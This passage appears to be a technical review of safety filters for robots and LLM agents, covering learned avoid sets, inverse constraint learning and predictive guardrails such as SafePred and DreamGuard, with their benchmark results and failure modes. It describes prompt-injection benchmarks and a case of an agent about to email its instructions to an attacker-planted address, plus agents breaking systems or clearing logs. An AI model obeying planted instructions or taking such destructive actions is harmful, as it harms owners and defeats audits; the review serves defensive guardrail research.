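Pandya and colleagues name data privacy breaches among the consequences that text labels fail to capture, but none of their experiments involves such a breach. Their method requires a simulator that reports outcomes, a fixed specification, and a decoder that recovers the relevant facts from the latent state. Some of these requirements are much easier to meet than others for the clinic's assistant that sends test results to relatives.

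The shopping filter trained for 80,000 iterations and at first chose almost all its actions at random, so nobody could train a clinic's filter this way on real patients. An engineer could build a mock clinic with invented patients and a hidden consent entry for each, and the simulator could report every disclosure made without consent. But it would only apply the engineer's definition of a breach. Unlike a cart total, which is the outcome the shopper cares about, the simulator's reports wouldn't measure what a disclosure does to a patient. Labels could come from real breaches instead, but a clinic may learn of a breach only when somebody complains.

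A fixed specification is easier to provide. The rule "Never disclose results without the patient's consent" can stay the same for everyone, with each patient's consent recorded in the state. But if patients disagree about what is private, such as whether having an appointment counts, ReGuard would need retraining for each definition. Training the shopping version took 150 hours on one graphics processor.

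The decoder is the hardest part. In the theory behind ReGuard, a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ maps the latent state $z$ to a true state, and $\mathcal{D}(z)$ has to stay outside the avoid set. Decoding is easy for the shopping page because its text includes the total price. But if the clinic assistant's text doesn't mention consent, a patient who agreed and one who refused can produce the same $z$, and no decoder can tell them apart.

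Most patients in the earlier example agreed, so a decoder that returns the most likely state will always return "the patient agreed", and the filter will allow every breach. Pandya and colleagues also describe a cautious version, in which the decoder returns every state compatible with $z$ and the filter allows an action only if all of those states are safe. This would stop the breaches but also block every proper message. Learning from average outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. If 3% of the emails lack consent, and a proper message scores +1 and a breach −1, the average score for sending is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the filter allows them all.

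The clinic could give the assistant access to its consent records. If each record is a simple yes or no, ordinary software can check it and the clinic doesn't need a trained filter. A trained filter could be more useful when patients express consent in letters or long conversations, because it might learn to recognise consent there.

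## Avoid sets learned from labelled images or named in a sentence

People can often recognise a harm that they couldn't have defined in advance. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out. A camera can't see where the sweets are inside the bag, and an engineer would struggle to write equations for how the gripper, the soft bag and its contents move together. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. Roboticists have therefore built avoid sets from labelled photographs, a single example image or a sentence.

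### A classifier on latent states

The bag of sweets comes from the work on latent-space reachability by Nakamura and colleagues, whose filter has two learned parts. A *world model*, which predicts what follows from an action, turns each camera image into a latent state $z$ and predicts the next latent state for any action. A classifier then gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which should be negative if the image shows a failure. To train the classifier, they minimise

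$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \delta - \ell(z)\} \ +\ \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max\{0,\ \delta + \ell(z)\}$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant. With $\delta = 1$, a safe image that scores 0.3 adds 0.7 to the first sum, and one that scores 1 or more adds nothing. A failure image has to score −1 or less to add nothing. If $\delta$ were 0, the classifier could achieve a perfect loss by scoring every image 0.

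Averaging the two classes separately keeps the more common class from dominating. With 9,900 safe images and 100 failures, each failure counts 99 times as much as each safe image. But the formula doesn't make $\ell$ shrink gradually as a spill approaches, so $\ell$ has the right sign, but its magnitude doesn't measure how close the spill is.

The value function is the familiar one, computed on the world model's predictions:

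$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\ \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\}$$

$z'$ is the predicted next latent state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over predictions when the world model gives several. Training also uses a discount factor. Because the filter learns from predicted futures, the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets during this stage. However, the average can hide a small risk, as it did with the few emails that lacked consent. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could instead use the worst of several sampled predictions.

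They first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because they could compute the exact answer there. The filter that used images classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that used the car's true position. Each filter then steered the car from 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable. The image-based filter avoided a collision in 240 cases and the other filter in 246. Learning from images made the filter only slightly worse in this test, but the labels were unusually good because the computer generated them from the car's true position.

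In the next task, the arm had to lift the green block and could touch and tilt the red blocks beside it, but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the end of the run, at step 28, when they had fallen. Nobody had labelled tipping blocks as dangerous, so the earlier warning came from the labels on fallen blocks and the world model's predictions. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the number with a toppled block from 18 to 10, and the arm completed its task in the other 40.

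For the bag of sweets, the team recorded 1,300 runs on a real arm. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled sweets. People labelled the images by hand. The test used a controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed. Without the filter, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four runs, losing a single sweet in three of them. If the filter made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The filter also did not interfere with a well-trained controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

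The same filter worked when the team changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar but the world model mispredicted how they would move, which would mean the labels were not at fault. The team acknowledges that the filter has no formal assurance, because it is subject to errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function.

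### An example image as the specification

A filter trained to prevent spills would need new labels and a new value function to make the robot keep one corner of the table clear. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) makes this retraining unnecessary by letting the user supply an image of an unwanted outcome, such as chocolates lying in that corner. The filter then avoids states that resemble the image.

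They measure resemblance by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Comparing the world model's latent states directly works badly, because those vectors also encode much that has nothing to do with the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small extra network, $P$, that keeps the features relevant to failure. For an example image with latent state $z_c$, the avoid set is

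$$\hat F_c = \{z : \text{sim}(P(z), P(z_c)) \ge \tau\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. During training, images drawn at random from the world model's data take the place of the user's image, so that one filter learns to handle many avoid sets. In a car simulation, the filter without $P$ classified 48% of the unsafe states as safe. Adding $P$ reduced this to 8.2%.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. Suppose people label 99 pairs of images as showing the same failure, and the user wants the filter to recognise 90% of such matches. The threshold is then the 90th highest similarity among the 99 pairs. A new matching pair has at least a 90% chance of reaching it if it comes from the same source as the labelled pairs. The 90% figure is an average over pairs, so the rate for a particular example image could be lower.

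The guarantee also covers only the similarity measure, not the learned value function that the filter uses to decide whether the robot can stay dissimilar enough from now on. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to that function and assume its errors are small.

In the car simulation, AnySafe's flexibility made its filter somewhat less accurate. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, about half AnySafe's rate across 50 different example images. But AnySafe's recovery policy kept the car safe from slightly more starting states, 92.4% compared with 90.8%. Users could also adjust how far the filter kept the car from the obstacle without retraining it. When the team labelled positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other as matching, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

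The team replayed 30 sweeps towards a forbidden region on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. With AnySafe, the chocolates came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. In another test, the example image showed a spot between two regions for which the team had trained separate fixed filters. AnySafe classified sweeping into that spot as unsafe, while none of the fixed filters did.

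However, $P$ determines which constraint the filter takes from the user's example. Agrawal and colleagues trained $P$ on the positions of the objects, so the filter treats a picture of chocolates in a corner as "keep objects out of this corner". The user may have meant "don't sweep food with a dirty brush", and a better threshold wouldn't correct that error. The method also needs detailed labels to train $P$, and the team tested only kinds of example image that were in the world model's training data.

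The owner of the clinic's email assistant could likewise pick one message that breached a patient's privacy and forbid anything similar. This might rule out emails sent to the same person, with the same kind of attachment, or without consent. The labels used to train the similarity measure would determine which.

### Naming the avoid set in a sentence

A person can use a sentence to specify which feature matters. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person can tell a mobile robot to avoid, for example, "the area surrounded by caution tape". An object detector that accepts free text finds this area in the camera image, and the robot projects it onto the floor and adds it to the avoid set. The robot then updates the value function, starting from the old one to save time. A real robot using this method stayed out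 of the taped area, whereas one that relied on an ordinary obstacle map drove through it.

The region the robot avoids depends on how the instruction is worded. In a simulated home gym, the instruction to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times as large as the true one, so at least 17% of the true region was missing. "Exercise station" produced a region about four times too large, covering most of the room. An instruction can also come too late. The update took three seconds in one test, and when the instruction was given 12 seconds into the run, the robot could not stay out completely.

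Tabbara and colleagues feed the sentence directly into the filter. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, combines two camera views, the sentence and the arm's position into one vector $z$. The filter estimates $Q(z,a)$ for each proposed action, as ReGuard does. Because $z$ depends on the sentence, the same movement can have a high value under "avoid the milk box" and a low one under "avoid the wine bottle". If the value is too low, the filter samples other actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the robot's original choice.

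A robot that already follows spoken or written instructions may still need such a filter. Tabbara and colleagues report that adding a safety constraint to such a robot's instructions can have little effect on its actions.

All their experiments were in simulation. In Safe Grab, an arm had to move a block to a goal area without hitting one or two named objects. Safe Wipe used the same objects, but the arm had to wipe dirt off the table. In Stack Blocks, a sentence named the next block to pick up, and the unfiltered robot always reached for the wrong one. The results table gives averages over 50 scenes for each task.

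| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter using exact positions | Filter using images and a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | Runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab | Runs that completed the task | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe | Runs with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stack Blocks, three blocks | Runs with the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
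| Stack Blocks, four blocks | Runs with the right order | 0% | 94% | 64% |

In Safe Grab, the filter that used images and a sentence cut the number of runs with a collision from 38 to 23, but the number in which the arm completed its task fell from all 50 to 20. The filter with exact positions also had collisions in 23 runs, so misreading the images or the sentence can't fully explain the remaining collisions. Tabbara and colleagues found that when two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter might steer the arm away from one and into the other. Images added another problem, because the arm and an object could overlap in the camera view without touching. In Safe Wipe, the filter with images did much worse than the one with exact positions.

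In Stack Blocks, the margin is positive only when the gripper is within about 5 cm of the named block. Every run therefore starts inside the avoid set, and even a perfect filter could not have kept the robot out. The filter is still useful because it guides the gripper to the right block, but the figures for this task don't measure the usual guarantee that the robot will stay out of the avoid set.

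Tabbara and colleagues also trained a separate filter for each object, to find out whether a shared filter was worse. With images, the separate filters had more collisions than the shared one in Safe Grab (56% compared with 46%) but fewer in Safe Wipe (58% compared with 72%). A shared filter is more practical when users may name many objects, because each separate filter takes several days to train.

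Speed would be an obstacle on a real robot. Choosing an alternative action took about 220 milliseconds, but the controller needed one every 50 milliseconds, so the simulator had to wait. Using the safety policy's action directly took 43 milliseconds and led to similar collision rates, but often to fewer completed tasks.

### Does the filter follow the sentence?

A filter could reduce collisions by keeping the arm away from everything. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene, named only one in the sentence, and drove the arm towards each in turn. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the other in 74%, so the filter distinguished between them.

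When they repeated the test with objects the filter had not seen in training, such as a moka pot and a yellow book, collisions with the named object rose from 26% to 52%, and contact with the other object fell from 74% to 60%. The gap shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, which suggests that the filter used the sentence much less. The 26% is not comparable with the 46% in the table, because this test drove the arm straight at the object. Transfer was better for blocks in new colours. With three blocks, the robot still picked them in the right order in 82% of runs, but with four blocks the share fell from 64% to 44%.

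The sentence names the object to avoid, but it doesn't define what counts as harm. In Safe Grab and Safe Wipe, the margin is the smallest distance from the arm, or anything it holds, to the named objects, minus a fixed threshold. The simulator computed this from exact positions during training, even for the filter that worked from images. "Avoid the wine bottle" therefore always meant "don't come too close to the wine bottle". An instruction not to spill the wine would have needed a different margin, and the team acknowledges that its filter is limited to the types of constraint used in training.

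### Vision-language models as failure detectors

Distances can't capture many of the failures that people care about, such as placing something heavy on something fragile. In principle, a vision-language model could label these failures by judging whether an image shows a violation of a sentence that says what to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 images of a simulated arm, half of which showed a failure. Each model received an outside view, a view from the wrist and a sentence naming the objects to avoid. The simulator's contact records provided the correct answers.

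The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 75.8% of the images correctly. It found only 56.4% of the failures and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless images. GPT-5.5 found 52.8% of the failures. Five models labelled almost everything harmless and found fewer than 10% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B found 85.6%, the most of any model, but also flagged 64.4% of the harmless images.

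Half the images in the test showed failures, but failures would be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose failures make up 1% of 10,000 images. Gemini would detect about 56 of the 100 failures and raise about 475 false alarms, so only around one alarm in ten would be real.

A filter might get several chances to detect a failure. If a contact lasted for five images and the misses were independent, Gemini would miss all five about 1.6% of the time. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because an arm that hides the point of contact in one image probably hides it in the next.

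Tabbara and colleagues concluded that these labels were too unreliable to define the avoid set, so they trained the filter on geometric margins. They still think the models could be useful as weak annotators. The results date from August 2026, and newer models may do better. But these labels described physical contacts, which the simulator could verify. To label a breach of consent, a model would also have to infer whether the person had consented, which no image shows.

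### What demonstrations can reveal about the avoid set

Instead of labelling failures, an engineer could use *inverse constraint learning*, which infers a constraint from demonstrations by someone who knows how to avoid them. If an expert consistently passes up a quick and rewarding route, the route is probably forbidden. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the inferred constraint is usually not the avoid set.

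A driver who always stops before the wall never enters a state from which she can't stop in time. The backward reachable tube is the set of those states, and she would drive in exactly the same way whether she was trying to avoid the whole tube or only the wall. No number of safe demonstrations can therefore show which of the two is the forbidden set.

The learning method resolves this ambiguity in favour of the tube. It first trains a learner on the same task without any constraint, then compares the states that the learner and the expert visit. Write $\rho(s)$ for how often each of them visits state $s$. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score

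$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite and the method marks the whole tube as forbidden. The proof assumes an ideal learner and an expert who sometimes visits every state outside the tube. Real demonstrations don't cover all of those states, so the method can also mark a harmless state as forbidden if the expert had no reason to visit it.

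Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars, one of which could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each. Both cars avoided the same round obstacle, but the method inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile car, and both regions resembled the tubes the team had computed separately. For a very agile car, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think the method seemed to recover the avoid set in earlier experiments because those experiments commonly used agile systems.

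The difference matters when another agent uses the constraint. Suppose the demonstrations come from a truck that needs 80 m to stop at 20 m/s, while the car in the earlier example needs 40 m. The constraint learned from the truck forbids the car from being 60 m from the wall at that speed, although the car could easily stop in time. If the car starts there, it has already broken the constraint, so no policy can satisfy it.

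If the constraint instead comes from the car, the result depends on how the engineer uses it for the truck. Qadri and colleagues treat the learned region as a new avoid set and work out which states the truck must avoid to stay out of it. This can make the truck too cautious, but it keeps the truck from hitting the wall. An engineer who used the car's constraint as the final boundary would let the truck get as close as 50 m to the wall at 20 m/s, which is too close for it to stop.

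Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from agents with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid, but they leave this for future work. With the car and the truck, this method would yield the car's stopping distance of 40 m rather than the position of the wall. To locate the wall, it would need a demonstrator that can stop almost instantly.

For a software agent, the dynamics include what it has permission to undo. Suppose a company learns a constraint from clerks who can cancel scheduled payments. They schedule payments as invoices arrive, then check them and cancel the bad ones, so the learned constraint allows scheduling unchecked payments. An agent that follows this constraint but can't cancel payments will pay the bad invoices. If the clerks couldn't cancel payments, they would check every invoice first, and the constraint learned from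 them would needlessly slow down an agent that can cancel.

The method can also go wrong when the log omits relevant facts. If the clinic's staff ask patients for consent by telephone, the log contains only the emails that followed. The state "results sent to the patient's sister" then appears often in the demonstrations, and the method infers that sending them is allowed.

### What carries over to software agents

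All five teams tested their methods only on robots, real or simulated, but some of the results don't depend on robots. The argument that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the avoid set from its tube holds for any system with states and actions. The conformal threshold would work just as well for pairs of emails as for pairs of images, if people can say which pairs match. ReGuard already applies reachability on latent states to language models, but its filter learned from distances and prices, not from people's labels.

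Labelling would be harder to transfer to a software agent. A person can label spilled sweets from a photograph alone, but the equivalent for a software agent is a snapshot of its records, which may not show whether the patient agreed. The sweets filter also learned from 150 runs with real spills, and a clinic can't stage real breaches for training.

The sentences that worked on robots referred to objects or places. Their closest software equivalent is an instruction such as "stay out of the payroll folder", which ordinary access controls can already enforce exactly. None of the five teams tested a sentence like "don't share results without consent", which describes a relation between a document, a recipient and a patient's decision.

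## World models that predict whether an action will lead to harm

A language model can take a sentence about consent as input, and its training text includes many accounts of what happens after people delete files or change settings. Several teams therefore use language models as world models for software agents. The model predicts what a proposed action will do, often in words, and a guardrail allows or blocks the action based on that prediction.

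Prediction matters because an action can look harmless when the agent takes it. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets a project running by changing the version of Python that the operating system itself uses. The project works, but the change breaks the package manager and other services that need the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. Another example is clearing logs, which causes no problem that day but prevents a later audit from tracing what happened. As with the car 30 m from the wall, the margin is still positive when the value is already negative. A *reactive* guardrail, which judges only the proposed action and the current screen, would probably allow both actions.

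### SafePred's predictions in words

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model first extracts rules from the owner's policy documents and merges duplicates. SafePred then adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.

For each proposed action, a language model receives the rules, the task, the current plan, up to seven recent steps and a text description of the screen. It writes predictions of the action's short-term effect on the screen and its long-term effect on the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that the agent can't undo. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulated sequences unreliable. The model then lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.

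If the score exceeds a threshold (0.7 in the published examples), SafePred explains the problem to the agent and suggests an alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action. In one example, an agent was about to run a script that needed administrator rights. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password" at the password prompt, scored the action 0.8, and blocked it. The agent then waited for the user to enter the password.

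SafePred's score doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. One agent kept clicking the same button while trying to create a bookmarks folder, and another was about to email its instructions to an address that an attacker had planted in a document. Both actions scored 0.8. The clicking only wasted time, but SafePred treated it as a risk because it broke the rule about serving the task.

### SafePred's results

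Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on 100 tasks from OS-Harm and 84 from WASP. OS-Harm is a benchmark of desktop tasks in which agents may obey malicious text or misbehave unprompted. In WASP, attackers plant instructions on web pages.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: kept to the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: kept to the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
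| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules added to the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

A language model judged whether the agent kept to the rules and, on OS-Harm, whether it completed the task.

The gain on WASP is large, but Chen and colleagues classify its attacks as short-term risks, so WASP doesn't test whether SafePred can foresee delayed harm. To test that, they selected 44 OS-Harm tasks, such as changing permissions or fixing code. Even with no guardrail, the agent kept to the rules in 41 of them. With SafePred, it did so in all 44. The general safety prompt achieved the same result, but the agent completed only one task with it. The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks,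 but its other figures imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. The direct evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm therefore comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks rarely represent such harm.

Better recognition of harm may not explain the WASP result either. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred classified 90.6% of steps correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. That difference seems too small to account for the 21-percentage-point gap in completed tasks, so SafePred's advice and replanning probably contributed much of the gap.

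The choice of predictor also mattered: the results in the table used Qwen3-Max, and with five other models, the agent kept to the rules in 92% to 98% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 19% to 38%. Chen and colleagues found that smaller models without extra training often classified reasonable exploration as high risk. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 1,400 predictions from larger models. With this model, the agent kept to the rules in 94% of tasks but completed only 23%, about the same as with no guardrail. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle new kinds of task.

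The main failure Chen and colleagues describe is that the predictor treated hostile text on the screen as a generic warning and did not separate real risks from harmless context. They attribute this to vague safety rules, which they note can cause errors even if the model predicts future states accurately.

### DreamGuard's learned risk state

Writing predictions in words takes time. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured 7 to 19 seconds for each SafePred check. Their own guardrail takes about 25 milliseconds because it predicts a vector instead of text.

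A small language model encodes the task, the latest observation and the proposed action as vectors. A recurrent network combines these vectors with information from earlier steps into a state whose size does not grow with the length of the run. It uses this state to predict the latent state that would follow the action, and gives the prediction two scores. The *immediate-hazard score* estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the *prefix-risk score* estimates whether the run is heading for harm.

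Lin and colleagues first trained the network to predict the encoding of the next observation, then trained it on runs with a harm label at every step. The target for the prefix-risk score is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before the harmful step, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps.

DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk score over time and combines it with the immediate-hazard score so that several weak signals add up. For example, three signals of 0.3 with full weight combine to $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$. It blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score is high enough, and pauses the run if the combined score is high enough.

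The prefix-risk score reflects what the agents in the training data went on to do, while the safety value function $V$ depends on what the best safety policy could still prevent. For example, if an agent reads the payroll file and publishes a summary in the next step, the training target for reading the file is 1, even though the agent could still have declined to publish. If the owner switches to a more careful agent, DreamGuard may stop runs that would have ended well.

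The training data came from SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. On other runs from the same benchmark, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of the harmful runs and 3.7% of the harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 runs of each kind. If the test was that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. SafePred intervened in 37.0% of the harmful runs and 44.4% of the harmless ones. This is far worse than its own paper suggests, but the test scored only detection, not advice.

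DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action. Intervening this early could be valuable for harms that unfold over time, but if a single call causes the harm, such as sending an email, it prevents no more harm than blocking that call would and leaves the rest of the task undone. DreamGuard also doesn't propose a safer action.

Lin and colleagues then attached several guardrails to a live agent running on GPT-5.1. Without a guardrail, 9 of 48 harmful cases ended safely. DreamGuard raised this to 35, and TS-Guard, the best reactive guardrail, raised it to 32. With either guardrail, the agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks. With SafePred, 20 of the harmful cases ended safely and the agent completed 35 of the harmless tasks.

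The clearest evidence that prediction helps comes from comparing DreamGuard, which scores a predicted latent state, with a version that scores the current one. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, the full system caught 77.2% of harmful runs with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, while the current-state version caught 76.1% with a false-alarm rate of 25.4%.

### Predicting an outcome and judging it

These guardrails predict what an action will cause and assess whether that outcome is harmful. In the equation for $V$, the dynamics $f$ are used for the prediction and the margin $\ell$ for the assessment. The basic latent filter for robots computes the margin with a separate classifier, so engineers can retrain that classifier on new labels without replacing the world model.

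SafePred uses one prompt to one language model both to predict an action's consequences and to judge them against the rules. The prompt includes the rules, and Chen and colleagues designed the model's prediction to describe only consequences relevant to risk. If a rule is missing, the prediction may therefore omit the harm that rule covers. Suppose an agent proposes to clear the logs because the disk is full. If a rule protects audit records, the model might predict "The access records for March will be lost permanently." Without that rule, it might predict "The disk will have free space and the installation can continue." Both predictions are true, but someone who reviews only the second has no reason to suspect that a rule is missing. Chen and colleagues didn't remove a rule and compare the predictions, so it is unclear how often this happens.

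One remedy is to have the model predict an action's effects without giving it the rules. For example, it can list the files deleted, permissions changed and messages sent, and another program or model can then compare the list with the rules. If the company later decides to protect audit records, it can search its old predictions for deleted logs.

Lin and colleagues argue against this separation because no prediction can include every consequence, and a model trained without regard to risk may leave out the detail that matters. Their results give some support to this argument. Without training on harm labels, DreamGuard caught 64.1% of harmful runs on ASSE-Security instead of 77.2%, although its false-alarm rate also fell, from 9.8% to 2.4%. But the test used the same kind of labels to decide which runs counted as harmful, so this doesn't show that DreamGuard can catch harms that nobody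 labelled.

The labels can also reflect a questionable idea of harm. In one SafetyDrift example, an agent has to update a vulnerable Python package. The labels mark its request to pypi.org, the public index of Python packages, as the harmful step, and DreamGuard stops the run there with a score of 0.92. One step earlier, the agent ran a `pip` command that queries the same index by default. The labels mark that step as harmless, and DreamGuard scored it 0.007. DreamGuard's scores match the labels well, but the two steps look up much the same information.

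### When the prediction itself is wrong

Prediction errors can be found later by comparing the prediction with what happened. If the model predicts that installing a new system version of Python will affect only one project, and the package manager breaks, the prediction was wrong. But if the model correctly predicts that an action will delete the logs, and no rule forbids deleting them, the outcome will match the prediction and the comparison won't reveal a problem. The error is then in the specification, as it was when the avoid set omitted the person on the crossing.

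Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested SafePred-style predictions with four language models. When the agent received the prediction only as advice, its adherence to safety rules in digital workflows changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. When the prediction could block an action, adherence rose for every model, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. However, task completion fell for three of the four models, by up to 8.4 points, and the agents used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, blocking raised the rate of confirmed safe success for one model and lowered it for three.

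Zhao and colleagues also found that, because most actions were harmless, the model could have fairly good accuracy while missing many risky cases. Its predictions of risk became less reliable the further ahead it looked. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the team corrupted the predictions, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from interrupting the agent and making it reconsider, whatever the prediction contains. Chen and colleagues didn't include this control when they tested SafePred, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from the predictions' content and how much from the interruption.

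### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Roboticists have developed ways to make a filter more cautious when its world model may be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why this is necessary with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data contained no example of the car entering one of them. When the team made the world model predict such an entry, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. The classifier then evaluated an ordinary image, so the filter treated the action as safe.

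Because the predicted state looks familiar, Seo and colleagues check whether the *transition*, the combination of a state and an action, is familiar. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement $u$, which is the entropy (spread) of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every network gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, $u$ is 0 because they all predict the same random result. If half the networks give heads a 100% chance and the other half give tails a 100% chance, the combined prediction is just as spread out, but $u$ is high because the networks haven't learned how this coin behaves.

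The filter adds every transition with high disagreement to the avoid set by changing the margin to

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The value function then also accounts for states from which the robot can no longer avoid an unfamiliar transition, so the filter can steer away early.

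Conformal prediction calibrates $\epsilon$ on runs that the networks didn't train on. This limits false alarms on new runs from the same source as the training data, but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar hazards.

In one test, none of the car's 1,000 training runs entered the forbidden region, but the filter still recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%.

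Seo and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The failure rate was 41% with no filter, 30% with the basic latent filter and 20% with theirs. Their filter overrode 38% of the controller's actions, compared with 7% for the basic one, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.

### Adjusting to observed errors

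Networks that learn from the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. In Cao and Bansal's test with the slippery zone, disagreement stayed low all the way to the collision, because the images looked familiar and only the car's speed had changed. Their own filter compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one it infers from the next camera image. It then assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by a similar amount, and uses the lowest value within that distance:

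$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le r} V(z)$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted next state and $r$ is the radius. A radius of zero gives the ordinary filter.

The filter sets the radius at a percentile of recent errors and adjusts that percentile after each error. In the simulated arm test, the target was for 20% of errors to exceed the radius, so the filter started at the 80th percentile. Each error larger than the radius raises the percentile by four points, and each smaller one lowers it by one. A fixed cap keeps the radius from growing so large that the search includes latent states with no physical counterpart.

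Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the true prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With their simulation settings, the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps of a 100-step run, and in close to 30% for very long runs. It doesn't limit how often the robot fails.

The method still worked well in 480 runs on a real arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed recorded throws under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, and with delayed camera images. With delayed images, the best competing filter rescued half as many would-be misses as this method did. The filter that avoids unfamiliar transitions coped well with the jerk, an unusual action, but responded too little when the images were delayed because they looked ordinary.

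### Unfamiliar pages and tools

For a robot arm, an unfamiliar transition may mean that objects are about to move in a way not seen in training, and the arm can often retreat. A software agent encounters new pages, messages and tools all day, and most are harmless. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a week, 200 of which involve a page or tool absent from the training data. Five of the 1,000 actions are harmful, but only one of those five is among the 200. A guardrail that blocked every unfamiliar action would stop one harmful action, miss four and raise 199 false alarms.

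DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was 3.7% on SafetyDrift, where its thresholds were set, but 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tools and attacks. DreamGuard scores risk rather than unfamiliarity, but a filter that measures unfamiliarity could have the same problem, because its threshold is also based on familiar runs. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from the new setting, but this helps only if the setting then stays much the same.

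Measuring familiarity by a tool's effects would raise fewer pointless alarms than measuring it by the words on a page. An invoice from a new supplier contains new text, but `pay_invoice` does the same thing with it as with any other invoice. A newly installed `sync_folder` tool is a better reason for caution, because it might copy files to a server outside the company.

Even then, blocking every unfamiliar call can be excessive. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, the worst-case shield forbade far less than the one that required ten records of each call, but stopped the adversary just as well. If someone can list what a new tool might do, the agent can often use it before anyone has collected much data.

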